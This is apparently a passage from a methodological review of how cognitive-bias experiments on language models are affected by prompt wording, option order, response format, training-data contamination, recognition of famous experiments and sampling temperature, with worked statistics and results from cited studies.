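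Researchers would need to give the same prompts to people for a fair comparison. Nobody knows the correct w for the 15 questions behind the human average of 0.49, so a model can match that figure without having the same bias, or miss it because it has more relevant information. If people and a model both relied too heavily on the lottery ticket, and their excess reliance grew when the crates varied more in weight, there would be a good case that the two scores reflect the same construct. A strong model that calculated the weighted average would score 0 for excess reliance throughout. Researchers would then have to check whether it also scores 0 when the prompt gives no figures to put into a formula.

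## How wording and answer format change the result

In Jhang's anchoring experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 relied on a number much more when the prompt attributed it to a reliable source. That change gave the model a reason to answer differently, but models' answers can also change when a researcher rewords a prompt without altering its meaning. Lin describes GPT models that seemed to share human preferences in moral dilemmas, such as a preference for saving more lives. Many of those preferences reversed when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

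### Parallel forms and the limit on validity

Suppose a researcher scores 30 models for anchoring under each of two wordings that are meant to be parallel forms. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the test's parallel-forms reliability. A high correlation means that the models that anchor most under one wording also anchor most under the other, while a correlation near zero means that the ranking depends on which wording the researcher used.

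Each score combines a model's true score, meaning its average over all suitable wordings, with an error specific to the wording. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true scores have a variance of 0.0150 and the errors 0.0225, reliability is 0.0150/0.0375 = 0.40. This limits what a validation study can find. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the anchoring scores go with some criterion, such as how often the models follow misleading figures in business documents. Even if the researcher measures the criterion perfectly,

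observed correlation = correlation with true scores × √reliability

The correlation with true scores is at most 1, so the observed correlation is at most √0.40, or about 0.63. Lin uses the same figures and notes that psychologists commonly expect reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 from established human tests, and that many measurements of language models fall well below this range. A weak correlation with the criterion might therefore mean that the test measures the wrong thing, or just that its wording adds too much error.

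Reliability limits how strongly a test's scores can correlate with a criterion, but only if the test's errors are unrelated to the criterion. If both tests offer options labeled A and B, and some models favor A, the scores can correlate for that reason alone. High reliability also does not establish validity. A program that always copied the anchor as its answer would get the same anchoring score under every wording, but it would not have the human anchoring bias.

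### Option labels and order

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured how much labels and order matter when neither option has an advantage. They showed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. Because they drew the sets at random, an unbiased respondent would choose each position about half the time.

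The prompts covered every combination of five features: the order of the sets, the order of the labels, whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question used "closer" or "farther", and whether the model had to explain its answer. This gave 32 prompts for each of 180 trios of sets. At temperature 0, GPT-4 chose the first option in 63% of its answers. When the labels were letters, it chose B over C in 74%.

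Replacing the labels B and C with the symbols % and * reduced GPT-4's preference for one label to 54%, but GPT-4 then chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. The worst prompt for GPT-4 was the one that many people would write first, with sets labeled A, B and C in that order and a question about which was closer. GPT-4 answered B to that prompt 92% of the time. For Llama 3.1, the worst prompt used symbols, and the model chose the first option 99% of the time. Asking for an explanation weakened the preference for the first option in GPT-4 but strengthened it in GPT-3, so a prompt that works well for one model may not work for another.

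In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a report from the Collective Intelligence Project, eight models comparing two texts chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Changing the style of the labels could move that figure by 5 to 10 percentage points or more.

In a bias experiment, a model's preference for an option's position can create an apparent effect. Suppose a framing study lists the guaranteed option first when it describes outcomes as gains, and second when it describes them as losses. A model that picks the first option 63% of the time, regardless of content, will choose the guarantee in 63% of the gain problems and 37% of the loss problems. The 26-point difference looks like the human framing effect.

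If the guaranteed option comes first in both versions, the preference can instead hide an effect. In this invented example, framing changes the log-odds of choosing the guarantee by the same amount in both rows, but in the second row the model also has a strong preference for the first option (adding 2 to the log-odds):

| Preference for first option | Guarantee chosen, gains (%) | Guarantee chosen, losses (%) | Difference (points) |
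|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| strong | 92 | 83 | 9 |

The log-odds ratio that Binz and Schulz used is 0.81 in both rows, so this kind of preference would not affect it. At temperature 0, where only the more probable option appears, the first model's choice changes between the two frames and the second model's does not. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes robustness studies for typically using temperature 0 and one answer per wording. This method can make a small change in probability look like a complete reversal, or hide a large one.

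A model's preference for the first option can also be larger than the effect under study. In *CogBias* (2026), three models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time in tests of response bias, while the manipulations for judgment biases shifted answers by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Researchers can balance the order and labels of the options, as they do with people. When Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 prompts, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each chose the second and third sets equally often. Brucks and Toubia recognize that choosing at random would give almost the same result in a balanced design with random sets. They therefore separately checked the answers against a rough computer measure of word similarity, and found that combining the prompts also made GPT-4's answers more accurate.

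### Asking for a different kind of answer

The response format can matter as much as the labels. Lin gives an example from a test of reasoning about other people's knowledge. GPT-4 gave no definite answer when asked whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or did not know. A test that used only the first question would make GPT-4 seem to lack an ability that it showed on the second.

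Jhang's November 2026 study separated the effect of changing the answer format from the effect of changing how the answer is scored. One format asks for several estimates of a probability, each with a weight for how likely the model thinks that estimate is. In one recorded answer, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, and the simple average is 2.3%. The model gave 2% when asked for a single estimate in another call.

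A separate experiment, which Jhang calls P2-A, compared a prompt that asked for estimates alone with one that also asked for weights. Asking for weights increased all three measures of error:

| Measure | Effect of asking for weights (points) | Effect of applying the weights to the same answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on probability problems with a calculable answer | +2.75 | −0.052 |
| Error on problems with two equivalent framings | +2.05 | −0.049 |
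| Gap between the answers to the two framings | +3.88 | −0.067 |

Applying the weights when averaging made almost no difference (last column), but asking for weights led the models to write different estimates. A researcher who only recalculated the averages of the weighted answers without the weights would have concluded that asking for them had little effect. The third row is the most relevant to bias research because the gap between framings is itself a kind of bias score, and asking for weights, which has nothing to do with framing, raised it by nearly four points.

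Another of Jhang's experiments varied the response scale. With smaller scales, the models repeated a percentage from the prompt much less often, but their answers to probability problems were further from the correct values. A researcher who measured bias by counting repeated numbers would have seen an improvement, even though the smaller scale may only have made the number in the prompt harder to give as an answer. Jhang leaves open whether the models relied on that number any less.

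### More detail and more instructions

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) studied the amount of detail in a prompt on a much larger scale. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, including anchoring, framing and availability (the tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind). A program filled in each scenario's names and numbers in 25 ways, and the researchers wrote each version at five levels of detail, making 27,500 prompts. They tested 45 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and many small open-weight models. They ran 20 of the models at several temperatures and collected 2,887,500 responses in total.

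Between 17.8% and 57.3% of the responses were consistent with a bias. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, and reduced availability the most, by up to 14.9%. But they increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behavior by a person's character instead of their situation, by up to 8.8%. So a researcher who used only brief prompts would rank the biases differently from one who used only long ones.

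The five levels are not quite parallel forms, though, because the most detailed prompts add true information about the scenario. One of the study's examples gives a friend's story about a frightening flight, then asks whether flying or driving is safer. If a longer version included accident statistics, a model could answer correctly from them, whether or not the story had influenced it. A fall in the score would then show that the model can use evidence, not that it relies less on vivid examples.

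Knipper and colleagues measured bias as the share of biased responses, rather than as the difference between two conditions. In one scenario, a model chooses between a certain 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average, and choosing the certain coins counts as a bias against losses. A model that always picked the first option could look biased or unbiased depending on which option came first. They also counted answers as unbiased if the scoring program classed them as unrelated to the options. If a longer prompt led to more evasive answers, the measured bias would fall even if the model's judgment stayed the same.

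Instructions can also change the result. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that telling models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. In *CogBias*, instructions intended to reduce bias made models much less dependent on the order of options, but reduced their accuracy in the judgment tasks by 4.4%. A system prompt that tells a model to be "a careful analyst" may therefore change its bias score.

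### Circumstances the prompt leaves out

When two prompts differ only in one number, a model may still respond as if other things differed too. Gui and Toubia (2023) found this in an experiment on prices, reported in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version) whether a customer in a grocery store would buy a product, using 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the usual price. For comparison, they put the same questions to about 1,000 people in the United States.

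People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first increased with the price and then declined, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. In separate prompts, they had the model fill in details the scenario left out. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiration date.

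Those associations are reasonable, because in real stores an expensive carton of milk often sits beside other expensive cartons. But the experiment was meant to show what happens when only the price changes. Gui and Toubia distinguish two questions that the same prompt could express:

- What would the customer do if someone set the price at $8?
- What do customers do in situations where the price happens to be $8?

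In causal inference notation, the first question is about P(purchase | do(price = 8)), the probability of a purchase when the price is set to 8. The second is about P(purchase | price = 8), the probability of a purchase when the price is observed to be 8. The answers differ whenever something else, such as the type of store, affects both the price and the purchase. Most of a model's training text describes situations of the second kind. The fill-in prompts show that the model associates these details with price, but they do not prove that the same assumptions produced the odd demand curve.

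The same thing could happen in a test of the sunk-cost effect, where people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. Suppose researchers ask a model whether someone would drive through a snowstorm to a concert they have already paid for. The only difference between the two prompts is that the ticket cost $20 in one and $200 in the other, but the model may infer that the $200 concert has a better band, which is a sensible reason to go. The bias score would then combine any sunk-cost effect with a judgment about the music. People might make that inference too, but random assignment at least makes their own tastes and budgets similar on average in both groups, while a simulated concertgoer has only the tastes and budget that the model supplies.

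Stating the missing facts, for example that both tickets are for the same band, keeps the model from guessing them but may give them too much influence. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are far less rigid. In another test, Gui and Toubia described each customer with between 14 and 30 characteristics. The first additions made the model's predictions more accurate, but later ones made them less accurate.

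Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment instead, including that the price was chosen at random and from what range. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase rate fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so the description of the experiment may not explain all of the improvement. The new role is also a problem for research on bias, because an expert could predict the sunk-cost effect in other people without showing it. Describing the design may also help a model recognize a famous experiment.

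For the sunk-cost test, the researcher could keep the role and say that both tickets normally cost $200, but that a random draw gave some buyers a discount. If the effect depends on assumptions about the band, this should remove most of it. Brucks and Toubia tested whether a similar statement changed models' preferences for certain labels and positions. GPT-4 chose the first option 64% of the time when the prompt said that the order and labels were random, and 65% when it said that someone had chosen them. Llama 3.1 favored the second option instead when given either statement. Unlike an inference about the quality of a concert, these preferences do not seem to depend on a belief about why the options are in that order.

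### People also respond to wording

Psychologists have known for decades that the wording of a survey affects people's answers, so it may seem unfair to criticize models for the same weakness. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared the two by giving people and models the same changes in wording. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to identify its emotion. For each text and wording, they collected ratings from ten people and 100 responses from each of five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

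The score for each change is how far it moved the distribution of answers, with 0 meaning no difference. People averaged 0.32 and the models 0.22, but most of the distance for people probably reflects the small samples of ten, so their higher average is weak evidence that they are more sensitive. Their scores were close to 0.3 for almost every change, even adding the word "or" to the list of labels. The models' scores varied much more with the type of change, between 0.02 and 0.10 for the added "or" and between 0.35 and 0.57 for a finer set of offensiveness labels.

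Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms affected people about as much as models, with a distance of 0.44 for people and 0.35 to 0.48 for the models. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive than models to spelling mistakes and reversed label order. Still, reversing the labels significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelled labels changed their answers about emotions.

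Human studies that use a single wording have a similar weakness to model studies that use a single prompt, though perhaps a smaller one. This is a reason to vary the wording for people too, but it doesn't make a model's score on one prompt more trustworthy. If a bias score rises and falls across the same wordings in people and the model, that is evidence of similarity. A match on the original wording is weak evidence if people's scores hold steady across wordings while the model's change sign.

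Framing effects are also responses to wording, but they differ from instability because a theory predicts which wording will change answers and in which direction. Prospect theory predicts that people will choose the guaranteed option more often when a problem describes outcomes as gains. It does not predict any effect from replacing "Case 1" with "(A)". A researcher can test for both by presenting each frame with every set of labels and in every order. The framing effect is stable if the difference between frames keeps its direction in all of these versions. If the direction reverses when the labels change, the original score was an artifact of the format.

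Whether a change in wording or format is irrelevant depends on the construct being studied. Option order is a nuisance variable in a framing study, but it is the manipulation in a study of order effects. Researchers should decide which changes are irrelevant before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a wording change irrelevant when the effect persists and meaningful when the effect disappears.

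### Treating wordings as a sample

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a bias, not about one sentence. One way to do this is to treat the wordings in a study as a random sample from all the wordings that would have been suitable. For item i, wording j and repetition k, the bias score is then

score = overall mean + item effect(i) + wording effect(j) + remaining error(i, j, k)

Here an item effect is how far one item's average differs from the overall mean, and a wording effect is the same for a wording. With I items, J wordings and K repetitions of each combination, the uncertainty in the overall mean is

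standard error² = (item variance / I) + (wording variance / J) + (error variance / IJK)

Suppose the mean anchoring index is 0.40 over 40 items, and the standard deviations are 0.20 for items, 0.15 for wordings and 0.50 for the remaining error. With one wording and 100 repetitions, the standard error is about 0.15, giving a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.70. Ten times as many repetitions would leave the standard error at about 0.15. Using ten wordings with ten repetitions each takes as many calls as the first design, but reduces the standard error to 0.06 and narrows the interval to between 0.29 and 0.51.

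A study with one wording cannot estimate the wording variance. It would report a standard error of about 0.03, which is fair for that wording but far too small for anchoring in general. Brucks and Toubia wanted to measure the effect of each prompt feature, so their statistical model treats those features as fixed, while allowing for random differences between the sets of items. Treating features as fixed is right for order and labels, which have so few versions that a study can balance them completely. Treating wordings as a random sample suits the scenario and question, which can be phrased in many ways.

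In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh apply a related method to simulated survey answers from six models. They list many defensible prompts, run them all, and calculate how much of the variation comes from each choice, such as persona, framing or temperature. This prevents a researcher from reporting only the prompt that worked best. But each share depends on which alternatives are listed. Including a few unusual personas, for example, would make persona look more important.

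A random sample of wordings is hard to draw because no complete list of suitable wordings exists. Ten paraphrases from the same language model may resemble each other, which would make the estimated variance across wordings too small. Independent writers who see only a description of the construct would probably produce a more varied set. Other researchers who haven't seen the models' answers could then reject any version that changes the task.

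Researchers also need to report the spread with the average. If the mean index is 0.10 and the standard deviation across wordings is 0.15, about a quarter of wordings would produce a negative index, assuming the effects follow a bell curve. Such a model has a small average tendency to anchor, but a single prompt could easily show the opposite. Averaging makes comparisons between models much more reliable. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.40, averaging over ten wordings would reduce the error variance from 0.0225 to 0.00225. This would raise reliability to 0.87 and the highest correlation that a validation study could find from 0.63 to 0.93.

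## When the model already knows the experiment

Contamination means that a model's training data contained a test's items, close variants of them, or its published results. Testing many wordings of an item cannot fix this, because contamination can affect all of them. For example, ten paraphrases of the Linda problem all have the same underlying structure, which may be well represented in the training data.

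Contamination can give a model four kinds of knowledge, which affect a bias score differently. The disease problem, the standard test of framing, illustrates all four. Among Tversky and Kahneman's participants, 72% chose the guaranteed outcome when the options were described as lives saved, compared with 22% when the same options were described as deaths.

| What the model has learned | In the disease problem | Likely effect on the bias score | Does new content remove it? |
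|---|---|---|---|
| The items | the text of the problem | none by itself | yes |
| The correct answers | the two versions are equivalent, so the choice should not change | hides a bias | yes, if the model learned only these answers |
| The human results | 72% and 22% chose the guaranteed outcome | creates an effect | mostly |
| How the paradigm turns out | people play safe with gains and gamble with losses | creates an effect | no |

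A model that has learned the correct answers only for the famous items, and not the general rule, will pass the test but may still make the same error in an ordinary business decision. Knowledge of human behavior can instead make a model look biased. If the prompt describes a participant in a framing experiment, a likely continuation is what participants usually do, so the model can produce the human pattern even if framing doesn't sway it in other settings.

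A model may well have learned all of this. Which part shapes its answer probably depends on whether the prompt asks it to solve the problem or casts it as a participant.

### Correct answers tied to familiar puzzles

Language models may answer the Monty Hall problem from memory. In the problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Switching doubles the chance of winning, though most people think it makes no difference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models from 2023 twelve tasks, ten times each. Six models answered the classic Monty Hall problem correctly every time, although their results on other tasks varied widely. One of the six, Llama 2 13B, gave sound reasoning in only four of its ten answers.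 On a version meant to make the problem easier for people, it was right six times out of ten, and its reasoning was never sound. Ten runs are few, but memorization would explain this pattern better than understanding would.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether language models' success depended on familiar wording. In a well-known puzzle, the solver must find the three fastest of 25 horses by racing five at a time. GPT-4 and Claude solved it significantly less often when the researchers changed only the kind of animal.

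Jiang and colleagues' experiment with the Linda problem is harder to interpret. They gave nine models 500 new problems of the same type, each preceded by one solved example, which was either the Linda problem or a similar problem about a man called Bob. Accuracy was significantly lower with the Bob example in 16 of 18 comparisons. When the models were not told to reason step by step, it was about 19 percentage points lower for GPT-4 Turbo and 54 lower for Mistral Large, but no lower for GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the name "Linda". But their Bob problem also has a different story and puts the options in the opposite order, so that the correct answer is second instead of first. By their description, four of the five types of test problem put the correct answer first. Unless they shuffled the options later, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would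 have done worse with the Bob problem even if Bob had been called Linda.

Researchers got a clearer result when they told the models that a question was a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy, the usual error on such questions. The hint made the models more accurate, so they could avoid the error but often didn't without help. A researcher who mentioned the fallacy in the prompt would have underestimated how often the models made it in ordinary use.

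### Newly written puzzles

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, also used new items to avoid memorized answers, as Binz and Schulz did. They wrote 150 problems modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 50 questions with a false assumption, and gave them to ten OpenAI models. They also tested 455 people. One problem describes a colony of bats that doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and asks when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, but the tempting one is 30.

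| Respondent, 2023 | Correct (%) | Tempting error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 |

GPT-3's errors could not have come from recalling wrong answers to these exact puzzles. ChatGPT-4's success is harder to explain. Most of its answers included written reasoning, which helps models answer correctly. But when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer, it was still right 88% of the time and made the tempting error only 10% of the time.

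Another experiment in the study suggests one reason. The researchers put solved puzzles of the same type into GPT-3's prompt before each new one. Accuracy rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples on problems like the one about the bats, and from 2% to 92% after two examples on problems about how long machines take to make things. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to human intuition that comes from practice. They also note that repeating a number from the question solves the machine problems, and subtracting one day solves the bat problems. If a few examples in a prompt can teach such a shortcut, thousands in the training data probably can too, and new numbers or animals would not prevent the model from using it.

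A puzzle on which the shortcut fails would be a better test. Suppose the cave starts empty, the same number of bats arrives each day, and the cave is full after 60 days. It is then half full after 30 days, but a model that had only learned to subtract one would answer 59.

### Knowing how a test works

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, by Han, Song and colleagues (2025), distinguishes remembering a test's items from knowing how the test is scored. The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four questionnaires about personality, values, morality and antisocial traits. The distinction also applies to bias experiments.

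| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from its number (similarity to the original, higher is closer) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in a missing keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | no clear baseline |
| Match items to traits (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the score for each response (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
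| Choose the response that gives a target score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

On average, the models' attempts to reproduce an item were no closer to the original than a general description of the trait was. GPT-5's attempts were considerably closer, so verbatim memory is a more plausible concern for that model. But nearly all the models could identify the trait an item measured, and most could work out which response would raise the score.

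Han and colleagues count all of these abilities as evidence of contamination. The evidence from the last three tasks is weaker, because matching an item to a trait may only require understanding it. Anyone who knows what "extraversion" means can guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures it, and that agreeing should lower the score. Rewriting the items would not remove this knowledge, however the models acquired it. The same kind of knowledge could affect a bias experiment, since a model that can tell which answer counts as biased can give or avoid that answer. Han and colleagues asked the models to aim for particular scores, so their results do not show whether models adjust their answers without being asked.

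### Recognizing an experiment and acting on it

Newer models often identify an experiment from its instructions alone. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examines studies that use groups of language models to simulate human societies. For its September 2026 version, the researchers showed six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from 576 such studies and asked what each study was testing. The models were right in 65% of cases overall, about 95% for bargaining games in which players divide money, and 43% for studies of cognitive bias in social settings. An earlier pilot with older models found an average of 51%, but it covered only 39 papers, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of improvement.

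Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that recognition of this kind undermines claims about spontaneous behavior. They were responding to Ashery and colleagues, who had language models play a game in which pairs earn points for choosing the same word. Over many rounds the models settled on a common word, as people do. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, the newest being GPT-4.1, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most could identify it as a coordination game and recommend repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. The models in Ashery and colleagues' experiment may therefore have learned a convention through play or reproduced what they had already learned about such games, and the outcome would look the same either way.

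The problem also arises with a bias score. Suppose a model answers from its knowledge of the paradigm in a share q of runs, with an average score of s in those runs and b in the others. The researcher observes

observed score = q × s + (1 − q) × b

An observed score of 0.20 could come from a model that has a bias of 0.20 and never uses its knowledge of the paradigm. It could also come from an unbiased model that imitates a human effect of 0.50 in 40% of runs, or from a model that has a bias of 0.40 and gives the textbook solution half the time. With more runs, the estimate would be more precise, but it still would not distinguish these cases.

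Asking a model to identify the experiment tests whether it can recognize the experiment when asked, not whether recognition affected its answers during the task, so it does not measure q. In a coordination game, repeating a successful choice is sensible whether or not the model recognizes the experiment. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage is an important concern, but maintain that researchers can still study group dynamics that depend on the model. Their examples include biases that emerge in the group and the size a minority must reach to change a convention.

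Knowing the experiment can also affect how people behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which an effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. To find out whether recognition matters, a researcher has to vary it and see whether behavior changes.

### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Joy Bose presents PsyAgentBench, which deliberately varies how recognizable the experiment is. In the named condition, the system prompt identifies the experiment, for example as a replication of Asch's conformity study. In the blind condition, it describes the same task as routine work. Bose ran each condition with both the textbook task and an invented version with the same structure, mainly testing gpt-oss-120B at a temperature of 0.7.

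Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about 37% of these trials. In PsyAgentBench, five scripted participants give the wrong answer before the model responds. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of symbols.

The framing test measures how much more often the model chooses the guaranteed option when the prompt describes gains instead of losses. Its invented version replaces the disease with a fictional failure in logistics. The sunk-cost test measures how much more often the model continues a failing project when the prompt mentions earlier spending. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B, as proportions, with Bose's approximate figures for people:

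| Effect | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.392 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.35 |

Naming the experiment raised conformity from 0% to 83.3% on the lines and to 39.2% on the symbols. The second figure is almost the same as the human rate, so a researcher who had used only the named prompt with invented content might have reported a close replication. But people conform without anyone telling them that the study is about conformity, and gpt-oss-120B did not. In some of its conforming answers, it stated the correct length and then said that it was following the group. (Some of Asch's participants also said afterwards that they had known the right answer, so this does not by itself set the model apart.)

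Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B conformed in fewer than 1% of trials under either prompt. Only one model in this study showed the effect of the label without further instructions.

The label also increased the framing effect. With the named textbook problem, gpt-oss-120B chose the guaranteed option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. Without the label, it chose that option almost every time in both versions. Such a strong preference could hide a real sensitivity to framing, as a strong preference for the first option can. Another of Bose's conditions helps to rule this out. When the prompt left the experiment unnamed and described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, its choices moved close to 50% in both versions, so a framing effect could have appeared. The effect was still only 0.037 for the disease problem and was slightly reversed, at −0.144, for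 the invented one.

The sunk-cost effect stayed within 0.02 of zero in every condition. Models have surely learned about this effect too, so knowledge of a paradigm does not always produce its usual result. One reason may be that people mostly write about sunk costs as a mistake to avoid. Another may be that the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. If the model almost never continued, with or without earlier spending, the test had little chance of detecting an effect. Bose suggests that a text-based task may not engage the loss aversion, pride and regret that seem to matter in people, but acknowledges that behavior alone cannot establish this.

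Anchoring hardly depended on the label. For everything except conformity, Bose tested only gpt-oss-120B. Bose used one fixed scenario for each kind of content and did not try other temperatures. The differences between named and blind prompts are far too large to be sampling noise, but those between textbook and invented content may just reflect the particular scenarios.

### What new content can rule out

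gpt-oss-120B showed a larger framing effect on the invented problem than on the disease problem. If it had simply recalled the published percentages for the disease problem, the effect should have been close to 0.50 there and smaller on the invented problem. The result is good evidence against verbatim recall, but it does not rule out knowledge of the paradigm, because a model that has learned what usually happens in framing experiments can apply that to a story about logistics. Bose also makes this point and adds that the model might follow the general pattern more freely when it has no specific published result to reproduce.

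A weaker effect on new content is also ambiguous. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols. Bose interprets this as a sign that the model recalled Asch's experiment. But the tasks also differed in difficulty. The Llama models made errors in up to 10% of the symbol tasks even when no group misled them.

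Greater difficulty would probably not explain this drop, since people usually rely on a group more when they are less sure of the answer. But it could matter a lot in other experiments. For example, an unfamiliar story may lead a model to miss a detail that a framing effect depends on. Researchers should therefore check that both versions produce similar answers without the manipulation, and use many scenarios of each kind.

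Making an experiment less recognizable can also change how much information the model has. Heider's balance theory predicts that people prefer groups in which, for instance, their friends' enemies are also their enemies. In an earlier simulation, each model received a list of who liked whom. *The PIMMUR Principles* compares this with a version in which three agents had to work out their relationships from conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Models that received the list frequently mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence that recognition played a part. But the models without the list also knew less about who liked whom, and they might have formed fewer balanced groups for that reason alone.

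Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game with unusual symbols would stop a model from recognizing its structure. They consider inventing a completely new game, but point out that researchers would then also need a new theory of human behavior to test. This difficulty is smaller for bias research, because researchers could write a new task for which two theories of anchoring make different predictions, and give it to people and models at the same time. The models would have no published result to imitate, although they might still work out what one of the theories predicts.

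### A deliberately wrong label

The named prompts in PsyAgentBench reveal that the task is an experiment, identify a famous study, and include the word "conformity", which could itself work as an instruction. Bose acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of these changes and that it still lacks an important control, in which the prompt gives the model the wrong label. For example, the prompt could describe the conformity task as a study of anchoring.

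Several labels together would be more informative. The table shows whether conformity should rise above the blind condition if only one of the three explanations were true:

| Label on the conformity task | Any experiment makes the model play a participant | The model recalls Asch's results | The model treats "conformity" as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a psychology experiment | yes | no | no |
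| a replication of Asch's line experiment | yes | yes | no |
| a study of conformity by an unknown psychologist | yes | perhaps | yes |
| a study of anchoring | yes | no | no |

Researchers could test whether a label redirects a model's behavior by using a task that allows two effects. Suppose a model estimates the number of bridges in a city. The prompt includes a lottery ticket numbered 20 and the answers of five other participants, all of them 120. With no label, the model's average estimate is 55. If the average falls to 35 when the prompt mentions an anchoring study and rises to 90 when it mentions a conformity study, the model is producing whichever effect the label names. If the average stays at 55 under both labels, the labels have no detectable influence on this task.

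Researchers could also use the correct label but misreport the finding, for instance by telling the model that people in Asch's experiment almost always resisted the group. If the model then stopped conforming, it would be following the result stated in the prompt rather than reacting to the group.

People should get the same labels as the model, because they may also change their answers when they know what a study is about. If the labels shifted people's answers as much as the model's, the effect of naming the experiment would not distinguish people from the model. The two would still differ in the blind condition, where people conform and gpt-oss-120B did not.

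## Temperature, repeated samples and the missing population

A researcher's choice of temperature can change a bias score even when the prompt stays the same. Repeated sampling creates a larger problem, because researchers may analyze a thousand answers from one model as if they came from a thousand people.

### The same preferences, different scores

Before producing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The following formula turns the logits into probabilities:

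p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the options. With two options, the probabilities depend only on T and the gap between the logits.

Suppose a framing study offers a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. For one model, the logit of the guarantee exceeds that of the gamble by 1.0 when the prompt describes gains and by 0.2 when it describes losses. At temperature 1, the model chooses the guarantee 73% of the time for gains and 55% for losses, a framing effect of 0.18. As the temperature approaches 0, the model chooses the guarantee every time in both cases, so the effect disappears. For a second model, the differences are 1.0 and −0.2. Its framing effect is 0.28 at temperature 1 but approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0, because the model then always chooses the guarantee for gains and never for losses.

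| Logit gaps (gains, losses) | T near 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 and −0.2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The two models differ only slightly, and each model's preferences are the same in every column. But a study at temperature 0 would report no bias in the first model and complete bias in the second. As the temperature decreases, the first model's effect rises to about 0.31 at a temperature of 0.35, then falls to 0.

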